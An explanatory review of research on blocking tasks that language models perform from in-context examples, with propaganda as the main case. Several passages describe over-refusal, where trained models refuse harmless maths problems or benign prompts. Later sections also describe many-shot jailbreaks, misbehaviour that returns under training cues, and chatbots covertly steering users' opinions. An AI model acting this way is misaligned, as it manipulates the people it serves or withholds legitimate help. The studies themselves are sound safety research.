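# Blocking specific text-generation tasks reached through in-context prompting in language models

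## What does it mean to reach a task through in-context prompting?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and people use it to translate, summarise, answer questions and draft documents. A user can get the model to do a task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without retraining the model or saying what the task is. Researchers call this in-context learning. A model's owner may want to block some of the tasks users reach this way, such as writing propaganda, while keeping every other task working.

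The text that a user gives to a model is the prompt. Here is one:

```
The train is late. => Der Zug hat Verspätung.
Where is the library? => Wo ist die Bibliothek?
My sister lives in Hamburg. => Meine Schwester wohnt in Hamburg.
The soup is cold. =>
```

A capable model continues with "Die Suppe ist kalt." Nothing in the prompt mentions translation or German. The three complete lines specify the task, because a German version of the last sentence best fits the pattern. Each complete line is a demonstration, which is an input together with its output.

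### From predicting tokens to performing tasks

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. Si, Backes and Zhang (2024), in *ICLGuard*, which proposes a way to switch off chosen in-context tasks, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these next-token probabilities:

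$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

To produce text, software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. It can take the most probable token each time or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed throughout.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and gave the kinds of prompt the names researchers still use. A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments, as many as fit in GPT-3's input. A one-shot prompt contains one demonstration, and a zero-shot prompt states the task in words without any. On TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Larger models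 often benefited more from demonstrations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in-context learning first emerged at around 100 billion weights, and better methods keep lowering that threshold.

Researchers define in-context learning differently. Brown and colleagues include both instructions and demonstrations, and *Nested Learning* (2025) also uses this broad sense, while Si and colleagues reserve the term for prompts with demonstrations.

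Much of the research uses classification, where the answer comes from a short fixed list. Suppose the task is to label film reviews as "positive" or "negative". Write $d=(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_k,y_k)$ for the $k$ demonstrations, $x$ for the new review and $C$ for the set of labels. The prediction is the label to which the model gives the higher probability:

$$\hat{y}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{y\in C}P(y\mid d,x)$$

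The predicted label can have a low probability, because it only has to be more probable than the other labels. If "positive" has probability 0.05, "negative" has 0.02 and other tokens share the rest, the prediction is "positive".

Open-ended generation has no set $C$. The model writes its answer token by token, each token changes the probabilities of everything after it, and many different texts would be good answers. This makes failure harder to define. A model that can no longer do a two-label task scores about 50% when the labels are equally common, but translation has no comparable baseline. To test whether a block on translation worked, an experimenter has to choose a measure of quality and decide how poor the translations must be to count as failure.

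### Why demonstrations work

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it met during pretraining, the initial training on general text. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, made the case for recognition with a proof. They model the pretraining text as a mixture of hidden tasks. Each passage comes from one task, but no label records which. Demonstrations then act as evidence about which task is under way:

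$$P(\text{task}\mid \text{demonstrations})\propto P(\text{task})\,P(\text{demonstrations}\mid \text{task})$$

Pairs of English and German sentences are far more probable in a bilingual phrasebook than in a recipe, so each added pair makes it more likely that the task is translation. Wies and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed grows only polynomially with the accuracy and certainty required. The proof assumes that every task makes up some minimum share of the pretraining text, that the tasks are distinguishable, and that consecutive passages are nearly independent. It covers only tasks already in the pretraining mixture, so it doesn't rule out that models also learn new ones. As empirical evidence, Wies and colleagues cite experiments in which random labels in the demonstrations barely reduced performance, which would be odd if the model were learning the task from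 those labels.

Other research looks for the mechanism behind in-context learning. Most language models are transformers, networks whose attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. When a token A appears, an induction head looks back to an earlier A, finds the token B that followed it, and makes B more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form during a brief phase early in training, at the same time as the model's ability to use its context rises sharply. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found an induction head that also helped to translate between English, French and German. It attended to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation came next, even when the languages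 ordered their words differently. The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning was strong in small models made only of attention layers, but correlational in large models.

Later experiments suggest that plain copying plays a smaller role than earlier work implied. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose output encodes the task as a whole. They disabled each kind in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights and measured few-shot accuracy. Disabling function vector heads cut accuracy substantially. In models above a billion weights, disabling induction heads while leaving function vector heads intact reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from their use of a different measure. They tracked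 how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads do matter for that. Many function vector heads also began as induction heads during training.

Some recent work treats the two accounts as compatible. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) separate heads that identify which labels are possible from heads that steer the model towards the right label for the input. They found that induction heads mostly belong to the first group, which gives induction heads a larger role than Yin and Steinhardt do. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reproduced both induction heads and a task-recognition circuit in one simplified setting. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) found, in theory and in tests on numerical tasks, that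 pretraining data with more weight on rare cases help a model select the right task but harm generalisation when training data are scarce.

If the recognition account is right, a model's owner will find translation harder to block. The demonstrations supply little of the ability. They elicit something the model learned in pretraining, which other prompts can elicit too.

### Naming a task and showing it

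The most obvious alternative to demonstrations is an instruction, such as "Translate this sentence into German." Users often combine the two. For example, *The Prompt Report* (2024) reprints GPT-3 examples that place the line "Translate English to French" above the demonstrations. The German prompt at the start of this section has no such line, but a model can still complete it.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether examples and instructions engage the same parts of a model. For the task of giving a country's capital, a prompt could contain example pairs, such as Japan and Tokyo, or the instruction "Map a country to its capital city". For each form of prompt, they identified the 20 attention heads that contributed most to correct answers across dozens of tasks. Only 7 heads were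 on both lists in models with 3 billion weights, and only 4 in models with 8 billion. They then averaged the output of the heads identified for instructions and added it to the model's internal state on prompts that gave no instruction. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50%, which shows that these heads carry information about the task.

Davidson and colleagues also observed that models can follow demonstrations right after pretraining but need further training to follow instructions. They scored heads by their effect on the first token of the answer, which suits short-answer tasks such as naming a capital better than essay writing. Even so, the partial overlap between the heads used for instructions and those used for demonstrations is a reason to test a block separately on each kind of prompt.

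### How owners change a trained model

An owner who wants a language model to behave differently usually trains it further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning that aims to make the model's answers fit human values, for instance by training it to refuse harmful requests, is called alignment fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to make the desired answers to example prompts more probable, but it contains no penalty for bad answers. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a model with 350 million weights only on the preferred answers from a collection of dialogues, and the probability of the rejected answers rose as well. Training on good examples alone therefore gives a model's owner no assurance that unwanted text will become less likely.

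Preference training adds the missing contrast. Each training item has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The older route trains a separate reward model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the gain $g(y)$ of an answer $y$, which is how far its log-probability has risen since the training began:

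$$g(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The training then minimises a loss that compares the gains of the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g(y_w)-g(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of it from before training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. The loss depends only on how much more probability the preferred answer has gained, relative to the copy, than the rejected one, and it falls as this difference grows.

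Hong and colleagues' own method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), does both jobs at once and needs no reference copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \text{odds}=\frac{P}{1-P}$$

$P$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so long answers don't score lower just because they are long. If the preferred answer has $P=0.6$ and the rejected one has $P=0.3$, their odds are 1.5 and about 0.43, and the ratio is 3.5. Training increases this ratio, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much it counts relative to the SFT term.

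All of these methods can update every weight or only a small addition. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the most popular kind of addition. The original weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen, and the layer computes

$$h=W_0x+BAx$$

where training changes only the narrow matrices $B$ and $A$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an inner width of 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers against nearly 16.8 million in the original, about 0.4%. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and fall behind when the data exceed what the adapter can hold. Adapters attached only to the attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had them, did worse than adapters on the other layers. One property matters especially for blocking: subtracting $BA$ gives back the original model exactly.

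Experimenters also need to know whether fine-tuning has damaged a model's ordinary use of language. A common measure is perplexity, which for a text of $m$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right)$$

If a model gives every token of a text probability 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens each time. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. If perplexity on ordinary text rises after fine-tuning, the model has become worse at predicting that text. Perplexity doesn't measure truth or usefulness, since a fluent falsehood can have low perplexity.

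### What "blocking" can mean

Suppose a model's owner wants to block translation into German. Success could mean that the model refuses, translates badly, or no longer has the ability to translate into German.

A refusal is visible, so a user with a legitimate purpose at least knows to look elsewhere. But training a model to refuse can have side effects. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to decline both questions they could not answer and unsafe requests. General capability fell substantially when the safety training came first, but not when the order was reversed. Such losses are failures of selectivity, the degree to which a block stops the target task without harming others.

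Si and colleagues first require that the model give incorrect probabilities for the possible labels when it is prompted with demonstrations and the target data. The user still gets a label, with no notice that anything is wrong. In translation, the equivalent would be a faulty German translation, which a user who doesn't read German might well accept.

Loss of the ability is the strongest of these outcomes and the hardest to establish. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing the influence of training data from a model's weights and suppressing certain outputs, and warns against treating the two as interchangeable. A LoRA adapter that blocks translation only suppresses it, because the model's frozen weights can still translate as well as before without the adapter. Not every owner would want the ability removed. Rafailov and colleagues give the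 example of a coding assistant that should understand common programming mistakes, so that it can correct them, but should not make them in its own code.

Any of these outcomes could produce a score of zero on a translation test. Reading the answers lets us tell refusals from bad translations, but it cannot show that the model has lost the ability, because even if it fails on every prompt in the test, it may still succeed on one that nobody tried.

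## Why would a model's owner want to block a task such as writing propaganda?

The owner of a widely used language model is normally a company, which can face consequences for how people use the model. Suppose a government agency uses a chatbot to write thousands of comments in the names of invented citizens. The comments mislead readers, break the company's usage policy, and may be illegal in some of the countries where they appear. An election authority may then ask the company to prevent more of them. Each of these is reason enough for the company to block the task.

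Companies already act on such rules by closing accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) repeats the company's ban on using its models' output for fraud or scams, and describes accounts it closed for running covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines these operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind them. Account bans come after the misuse, though, and a model that couldn't do the task would spare the company some of that work.

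### Rules that have little to do with values

Si and colleagues give more ordinary examples of uses an owner might want to block. Teenagers could use demonstrations to run a task on adult material, and other users could run one on copyrighted or sensitive data. They worry about accountability, because such uses might implicate the owner in something unlawful. They also expect demands from outside the company, such as a rule against using language models to judge the sentiment of a particular political group's tweets. The owner would then have to make the model comply.

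Sorting tweets into positive and negative is the same task as sorting film reviews, which is harmless. An owner would object to it because of who wrote the tweets and what somebody might do with the labels. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests has no obvious reason to refuse this one. Copyright raises a similar difficulty, because the prompt may not show whether the user has permission to process the text. Whether to allow adult material depends on the user's age.

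Si and colleagues call their goal "applicability authorization", which means control over which data a model will work on, rather than who may use it. They took the idea from research on image recognition, in which a patch made a model that reads handwritten digits useless on a second collection of handwritten digits. The owner in that case wants the model to work on one collection and not the other, and no moral values are at stake in the choice.

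Rules of this kind also change, and an owner may receive new requests from month to month. Si and colleagues consider it impractical to rebuild the model each time, so they prefer a small removable module. They assume that the owner can find examples of the forbidden data in the model's usage logs or get them from whoever made the request. If the requester supplies the examples, an outsider helps determine what the model will stop doing, so the owner has to check that the examples cover no more than the request justifies.

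Most people would agree that covert propaganda is wrong, so training a model towards human values should at least aim to prevent it. Of the tasks an owner might want to block, propaganda also has the most evidence of actual misuse.

### Propaganda from GPT-3

Researchers worried about automated propaganda as soon as GPT-3 appeared. In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. The model was best at producing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little human help. It wrote medium-length stories well and rewrote news articles from a new point of view reasonably well, although CSET's test of rewriting was small. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. With a person choosing among its outputs, it took only minutes to write messages aimed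 at particular religious or ethnic groups. In a survey, the share of people who opposed sanctions on China doubled after respondents read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people.

CSET attributed part of this performance to prompts that people had written carefully. Some tasks needed longer prompts than others, and a headline could be enough to start a story. CSET concluded that people would still be needed to run a campaign, but that GPT-3 would let them produce passable messages on a much larger scale.

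Josh Goldstein and colleagues used worked examples to generate propaganda in a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data. The results appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns linked to Russia and Iran and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same points. For each article, the prompt contained a sentence or two with the main point, along with three other propaganda articles on unrelated subjects to show the model what style and structure to follow. Such a prompt doesn't have to include the word "propaganda", just as the German prompt in the previous section didn't have to include the word "translate".

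Goldstein and colleagues then asked more than 8,000 American adults whether they agreed with the claims. Agreement was 24.4% among people who had read no article on the subject, 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda, and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3, a model that is now six years old, therefore produced most of the originals' effect on agreement. The experiment measured agreement immediately after people read an article the researchers gave them, so it doesn't show how many would have come across the article on their own or still believed its claims a month later.

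### What operators use the models for now

OpenAI's reports from 2026 describe operations that used ChatGPT for several kinds of work. In a campaign that OpenAI exposed in August, accounts that very likely belonged to people in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. ChatGPT wrote social media posts advertising the institute's articles, but it did not write the articles, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One operator had the model write German posts criticising Ukraine, the European Union and the German government. Another had it design logos for a dozen Telegram channels and summarise the channels' activity in Russian.

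The posts typically got few views, while the Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of the third of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

Two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China were less successful. One of them produced comments and images claiming that data centres were driving up household electricity prices, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) gives no evidence that this campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

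OpenAI disclosed the most successful operations in October, in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. Johnson (2026) recounts in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that a Russian group ran a supposed Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The group also spread a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to announce that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the Bolivian government had to deny it. An Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, though the articles often drew little reaction from readers. OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 out of 6 and the Iranian one 4, whereas few of the campaigns it had tracked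 before had risen above 1 or 2.

Propaganda text was only part of what the operators wanted from ChatGPT. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they used it for fake leaked documents, while much of the think tank's published research came from local employees who apparently didn't know they worked for Russians. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators also used it to write updates for their bosses. A block on propaganda would not stop the updates, logos or summaries, and an owner could not block those without taking away things that ordinary customers use every day.

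The writing also doesn't seem to determine how many people a campaign reaches. In the operations that OpenAI described in February, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter most. This fits CSET's 2021 advice to target the fake accounts that spread a campaign's messages instead of trying to establish who or what wrote them. The best argument for blocking the writing as well is that it deprives campaigns of cheap labour, because an operation that has to pay writers can run fewer accounts in fewer languages.

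These reports show that propagandists use these models and what they use them for, but not how common this is. A company can describe only the operations it catches, and the reports are also selective. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It lists influence operations among seven areas of harm and state propaganda institutions among those responsible, but it presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse.

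### How far AI can change people's minds

A company has more reason to block AI-written persuasion if it works, and several large experiments from 2026 show a strong effect on people who are paying attention. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and Claude models were the most persuasive.

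*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included four world champions of competitive debating, who helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The table shows the change in agreement compared with the control group.

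| Persuader | Change in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The models' advantage came largely from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

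In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with a model also raised the average donation, by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser. But when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the policy discussions again, typically ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

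All of these participants had agreed to hold a conversation in a study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

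Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21, though the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

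One cause was that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. This can't be the only cause, because participants whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument. The covert group also rated the chatbot as somewhat more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

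Who is doing the persuading matters to an owner deciding what to block. In the covert experiment, it was the company behind the chatbot, and blocking users' prompts would not prevent that. In the operations OpenAI's reports describe, users took text from a model and showed it to other people. Those people don't choose to have a 14-minute debate, so the largest effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured are probably greater than a batch of social media comments can produce. Their results are a better guide to automated accounts that hold conversations with voters. For an article that somebody reads once, the closest evidence is from Goldstein and colleagues, who found a substantial immediate effect.

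### Who should decide what a model may write

Persuasion is lawful, and much of it is useful. The model that outperformed the canvassers was raising money for a children's charity. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap, capable persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals, and that conversations full of accurate information could leave citizens better informed. A block on all persuasion would prevent these benefits.

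An owner can reply that the target is deception, not persuasion. OpenAI's definition of an influence operation also depends on people hiding who they are. But this rule is hard to build into a model, because a paragraph criticising Ukraine can have the same wording whether it is a columnist's honest opinion or the work of a fake think tank. The model receives the prompt but not the identity of the account that will post the answer. An owner who blocks by content will therefore stop some honest writers and miss some propagandists. An investigator who can see the accounts has a better chance of telling them apart.

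A deeper objection is that if a few companies supply the models that everyone uses to write, those companies can affect public argument by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could then pass from the users of persuasive AI to its suppliers, even if every user had equal access. One reason to take this warning seriously is that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects, an episode that Velez and colleagues use to introduce their study. The flexibility that Si and colleagues want adds to the concern. If an owner can block a new task with a small module and some examples from whoever requests the block, a government can request a block on criticism of itself, and the owner can no longer refuse by saying the change would be too expensive.

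Defenders of blocking can answer that a company which blocks nothing has also made a choice. Hackenburg and colleagues found that audiences are bad at spotting false claims, so the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend heavily on the people who build and deploy the models. Velez and colleagues add that a chatbot's bias has to show up in its answers, so independent auditors can look for it by asking the same questions over time. This defense is good when the model openly refuses, but weaker for the kind of block that Si and colleagues propose, in which the model keeps answering but gives wrong answers. Auditors would have to work out whether a bad answer was a deliberate restriction or an ordinary mistake, and users would have no refusal to complain about. An owner who blocks propaganda should therefore publish the list of blocked tasks.

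Finally, a determined propagandist who is blocked from one model can use another. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an actor whose influence operation OpenAI had disrupted was also behind a later one that Anthropic exposed. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run a model with downloadable weights, without a company monitoring its use. In one case from February 2026, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help. They described an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on its own machines.

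This objection is strong against the claim that blocking will stop well-funded states, but weaker against an owner's other motives. A company may want to obey the law, honour a request or enforce its own policy regardless of what other models can do, and less capable operators may not bother to set up their own model.

Blocking can also make propagandists harder to catch. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Japan's prime minister because the user returned to ChatGPT to edit those status reports, and it uncovered the Burke Institute network after it began investigating AI-generated posts. If every model refused such users at the first attempt, more of them would move to models that nobody monitors, and OpenAI would no longer be able to trace the accounts, websites and invented experts used alongside the text.

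## Why might fine-tuning for human values miss prompts that contain examples?

Companies already train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Si and colleagues think this training won't be enough to block propaganda. They write that alignment methods "do not work well for ICL data" (ICL is in-context learning). If they are right, a model that refuses to write propaganda when a user asks for it might still write some when the prompt includes three examples.

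Five arguments could support this view, but only some are specific to examples. The others apply just as well to a prompt that states the task in words.

### Training on plain requests

Alignment fine-tuning typically trains a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the requests usually resemble short chat messages. A prompt with 16 demonstrations looks quite different, so the learned refusals may not carry over to it.

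Training a model to refuse some prompts seems to make it refuse similar ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured how strongly a training step on one prompt changes a model's answers to another. Harmful prompts are close to one another by this measure, so training the model to refuse some of them teaches it to refuse others. Harmless prompts that look harmful are also close to the harmful ones, so the model starts refusing those too.

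In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this effect fades. They removed the harmful part of each harmful request in a training set and kept the rest of the wording. They then reworded these harmless versions in three steps, each less like the original. A model trained on refusals and ordinary instructions refused 71% of the harmless versions before rewording, 64% after the second step and 45% after the third, which dropped several details. Before the training, it had refused fewer than 4%. Refusals therefore become less common as prompts grow less like the training prompts, but the decline is slow. None of the prompts contained demonstrations, so these figures don't show how far a prompt with demonstrations would be from the training prompts.

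Fine-tuning can also generalise more narrowly than in-context learning does. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught invented facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, either by fine-tuning it or by putting the training text in its prompt. In one dataset, the sentences gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description, such as the title of a film the person directed. The test gave the description and asked for the name. The fine-tuned model got almost every question wrong, while the model with the sentences in its prompt got almost every one right.

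The difference was smaller in a dataset of 110 linked categories, where the fine-tuned model could also infer the answer from related facts. It nearly disappeared for categories with only one fact in the training text.

These results suggest that a model learns more flexibly from a user's demonstrations, which are in the prompt, than from an owner's prohibition, which is in the weights. But Lampinen and colleagues taught facts, not refusals, and tested only one model. They also found that fine-tuning often matched or beat in-context learning once they had a model write rephrasings of the training text and inferences from it, and added these to the training data. An owner could do the equivalent by including prompts with demonstrations in the safety training.

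A model's owner might not notice that fine-tuning needs to cover prompts containing examples, because safety tests also tend to use plain requests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how such tests can mislead. It studied models that had picked up broad misbehaviour from a narrow set of bad training examples, such as insecure code. Common remedies, including further training on harmless data, appeared to work, but the misbehaviour came back when the researchers added cues from the original training to the test prompts.

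### An ability that nobody set out to train

Si and colleagues also point out that in-context learning was never one of the model's training objectives. They ask how an owner can regulate a capability that developers did not deliberately train.

This is a weak reason to expect fine-tuning to fail. Developers didn't train GPT-3 specifically to answer trivia questions either. Pretraining rewards anything that helps predict the next token. Using patterns from earlier in the text helps a great deal, which is presumably why Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form so early. Knowing how a model acquired an ability also isn't enough to tell whether later training can change it. ICLGuard itself uses fine-tuning to switch off in-context tasks.

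Language models learn to refuse only after pretraining, in the same training that teaches them to follow instructions. Refusals might therefore depend on the attention heads that handle instructions, which overlap only partly with those that handle demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues found that adding the internal representation of an instruction to that of the demonstrations helped further, so each seems to contain something the other lacks. They didn't study refusals, however, and nobody has yet shown that refusals depend on one set of heads more than the other.

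### Prompts without trigger words

Examples in a prompt can demonstrate a task without naming it. If a model refuses because a prompt contains certain words, it may not refuse when the examples leave those words out.

Xue and colleagues found that refusals attach to wording, including wording that has nothing to do with harm. For example, one training request asked for help making a video of fake customer testimonials. A model that learns to refuse it can also learn to associate refusal with "Can you help me" and "create a video". In one experiment, they trained a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and about 22,000 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. It then refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. When they replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless prompts that shared wording with the harmful ones, the model refused only 1% of the maths problems,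 but it complied with 8% of harmful requests on one test, up from 1%.

A model that refuses to do arithmetic has clearly not learned to recognise harm, but its refusals may not depend on exact words. Light rewording made little difference in these experiments, and the harmless prompts that the model refused had internal representations similar to those of the trigger phrases. A prompt containing three propaganda articles also gives the model many features it could recognise, even if nothing labels them as propaganda.

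The argument is more convincing for tasks whose examples look harmless. An owner might want to stop a model from labelling the sentiment of one political group's tweets. The examples in a prompt for that task are just labelled tweets, and nothing in them resembles a harmful request.

### Demonstrations that compete with refusals

Even if a model recognises a request as harmful, the rest of the prompt can influence what it does. Researchers have found that a prompt with many examples of a model complying with harmful requests can lead some models to comply with a new one.

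Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded two models' internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts presented on their own. The representations fell into a harmful group and a harmless group. As the researchers placed more of these examples before a fixed harmful request, the request's representation moved step by step from the harmful group towards the harmless one in both models.

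They interpret this drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning. Let $Z(x)$ be the representation of a request $x$ on its own, $Z^*(x)$ its representation after $N$ demonstrations $(x_i,y_i)$, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss on a demonstration. Then

$$Z^*(x)\approx Z(x)-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x_i,y_i)$$

The last term is the change that one small training step on the same demonstrations would cause, and $\eta$ is the step size. On this view, a prompt full of bad examples undoes safety training much as retraining on them would, except that the effect ends with the conversation.

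The formula is an interpretation of the drift and does not establish its cause, because its derivation assumes that reading demonstrations is equivalent to a training step. The formula also averages over the demonstrations, so it doesn't explain why the drift grows as more are added unless $\eta$ grows too.

Chen and colleagues used the same idea in a simple defence that adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after everything the user has written. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests in one test from 63.5% to 4.2%. Putting the example at the start of the prompt reduced it only to 58%. The defence had little effect on ordinary use. With it, the model refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts in one collection, up from 9.0% without it, whereas a defence that retrained the model raised this to 28%.

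The added example can't change the representation of the request itself, because it comes after the request and in these models information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. The proposed explanation, that the example works by pulling the request's representation back towards the harmful group, is therefore doubtful. The example must act afterwards, as the model begins its answer. A simpler explanation may be that a refusal is the last thing the model reads before answering.

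The defence also depends on refusals the model has already learned. An owner could use it to protect existing safety training, but would have less reason to expect it to block a task the model has never refused.

### Rules that are not human values

Fine-tuning for human values would not cover a company's own rules, such as a ban on labelling one group's tweets, whether the user gave examples or asked in plain words.

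The limitation comes from the aim of the training, which an owner can change. *Alignment Studio* (2024) describes using supervised fine-tuning to adapt IBM's Granite model to the company's conduct guidelines. When a user asked about buying software, the adapted model's answer followed the policy more closely than the original's. Its answer to an employee who wanted to volunteer as a software developer was correct but left out some details of the policy.

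Models can struggle to apply company rules even when the prompt contains no examples. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) created 30 fictional organisations with rules about what their chatbots may and may not say, then wrote requests to which several rules applied at once. The nine models they tested handled 33.1% of these requests incorrectly.

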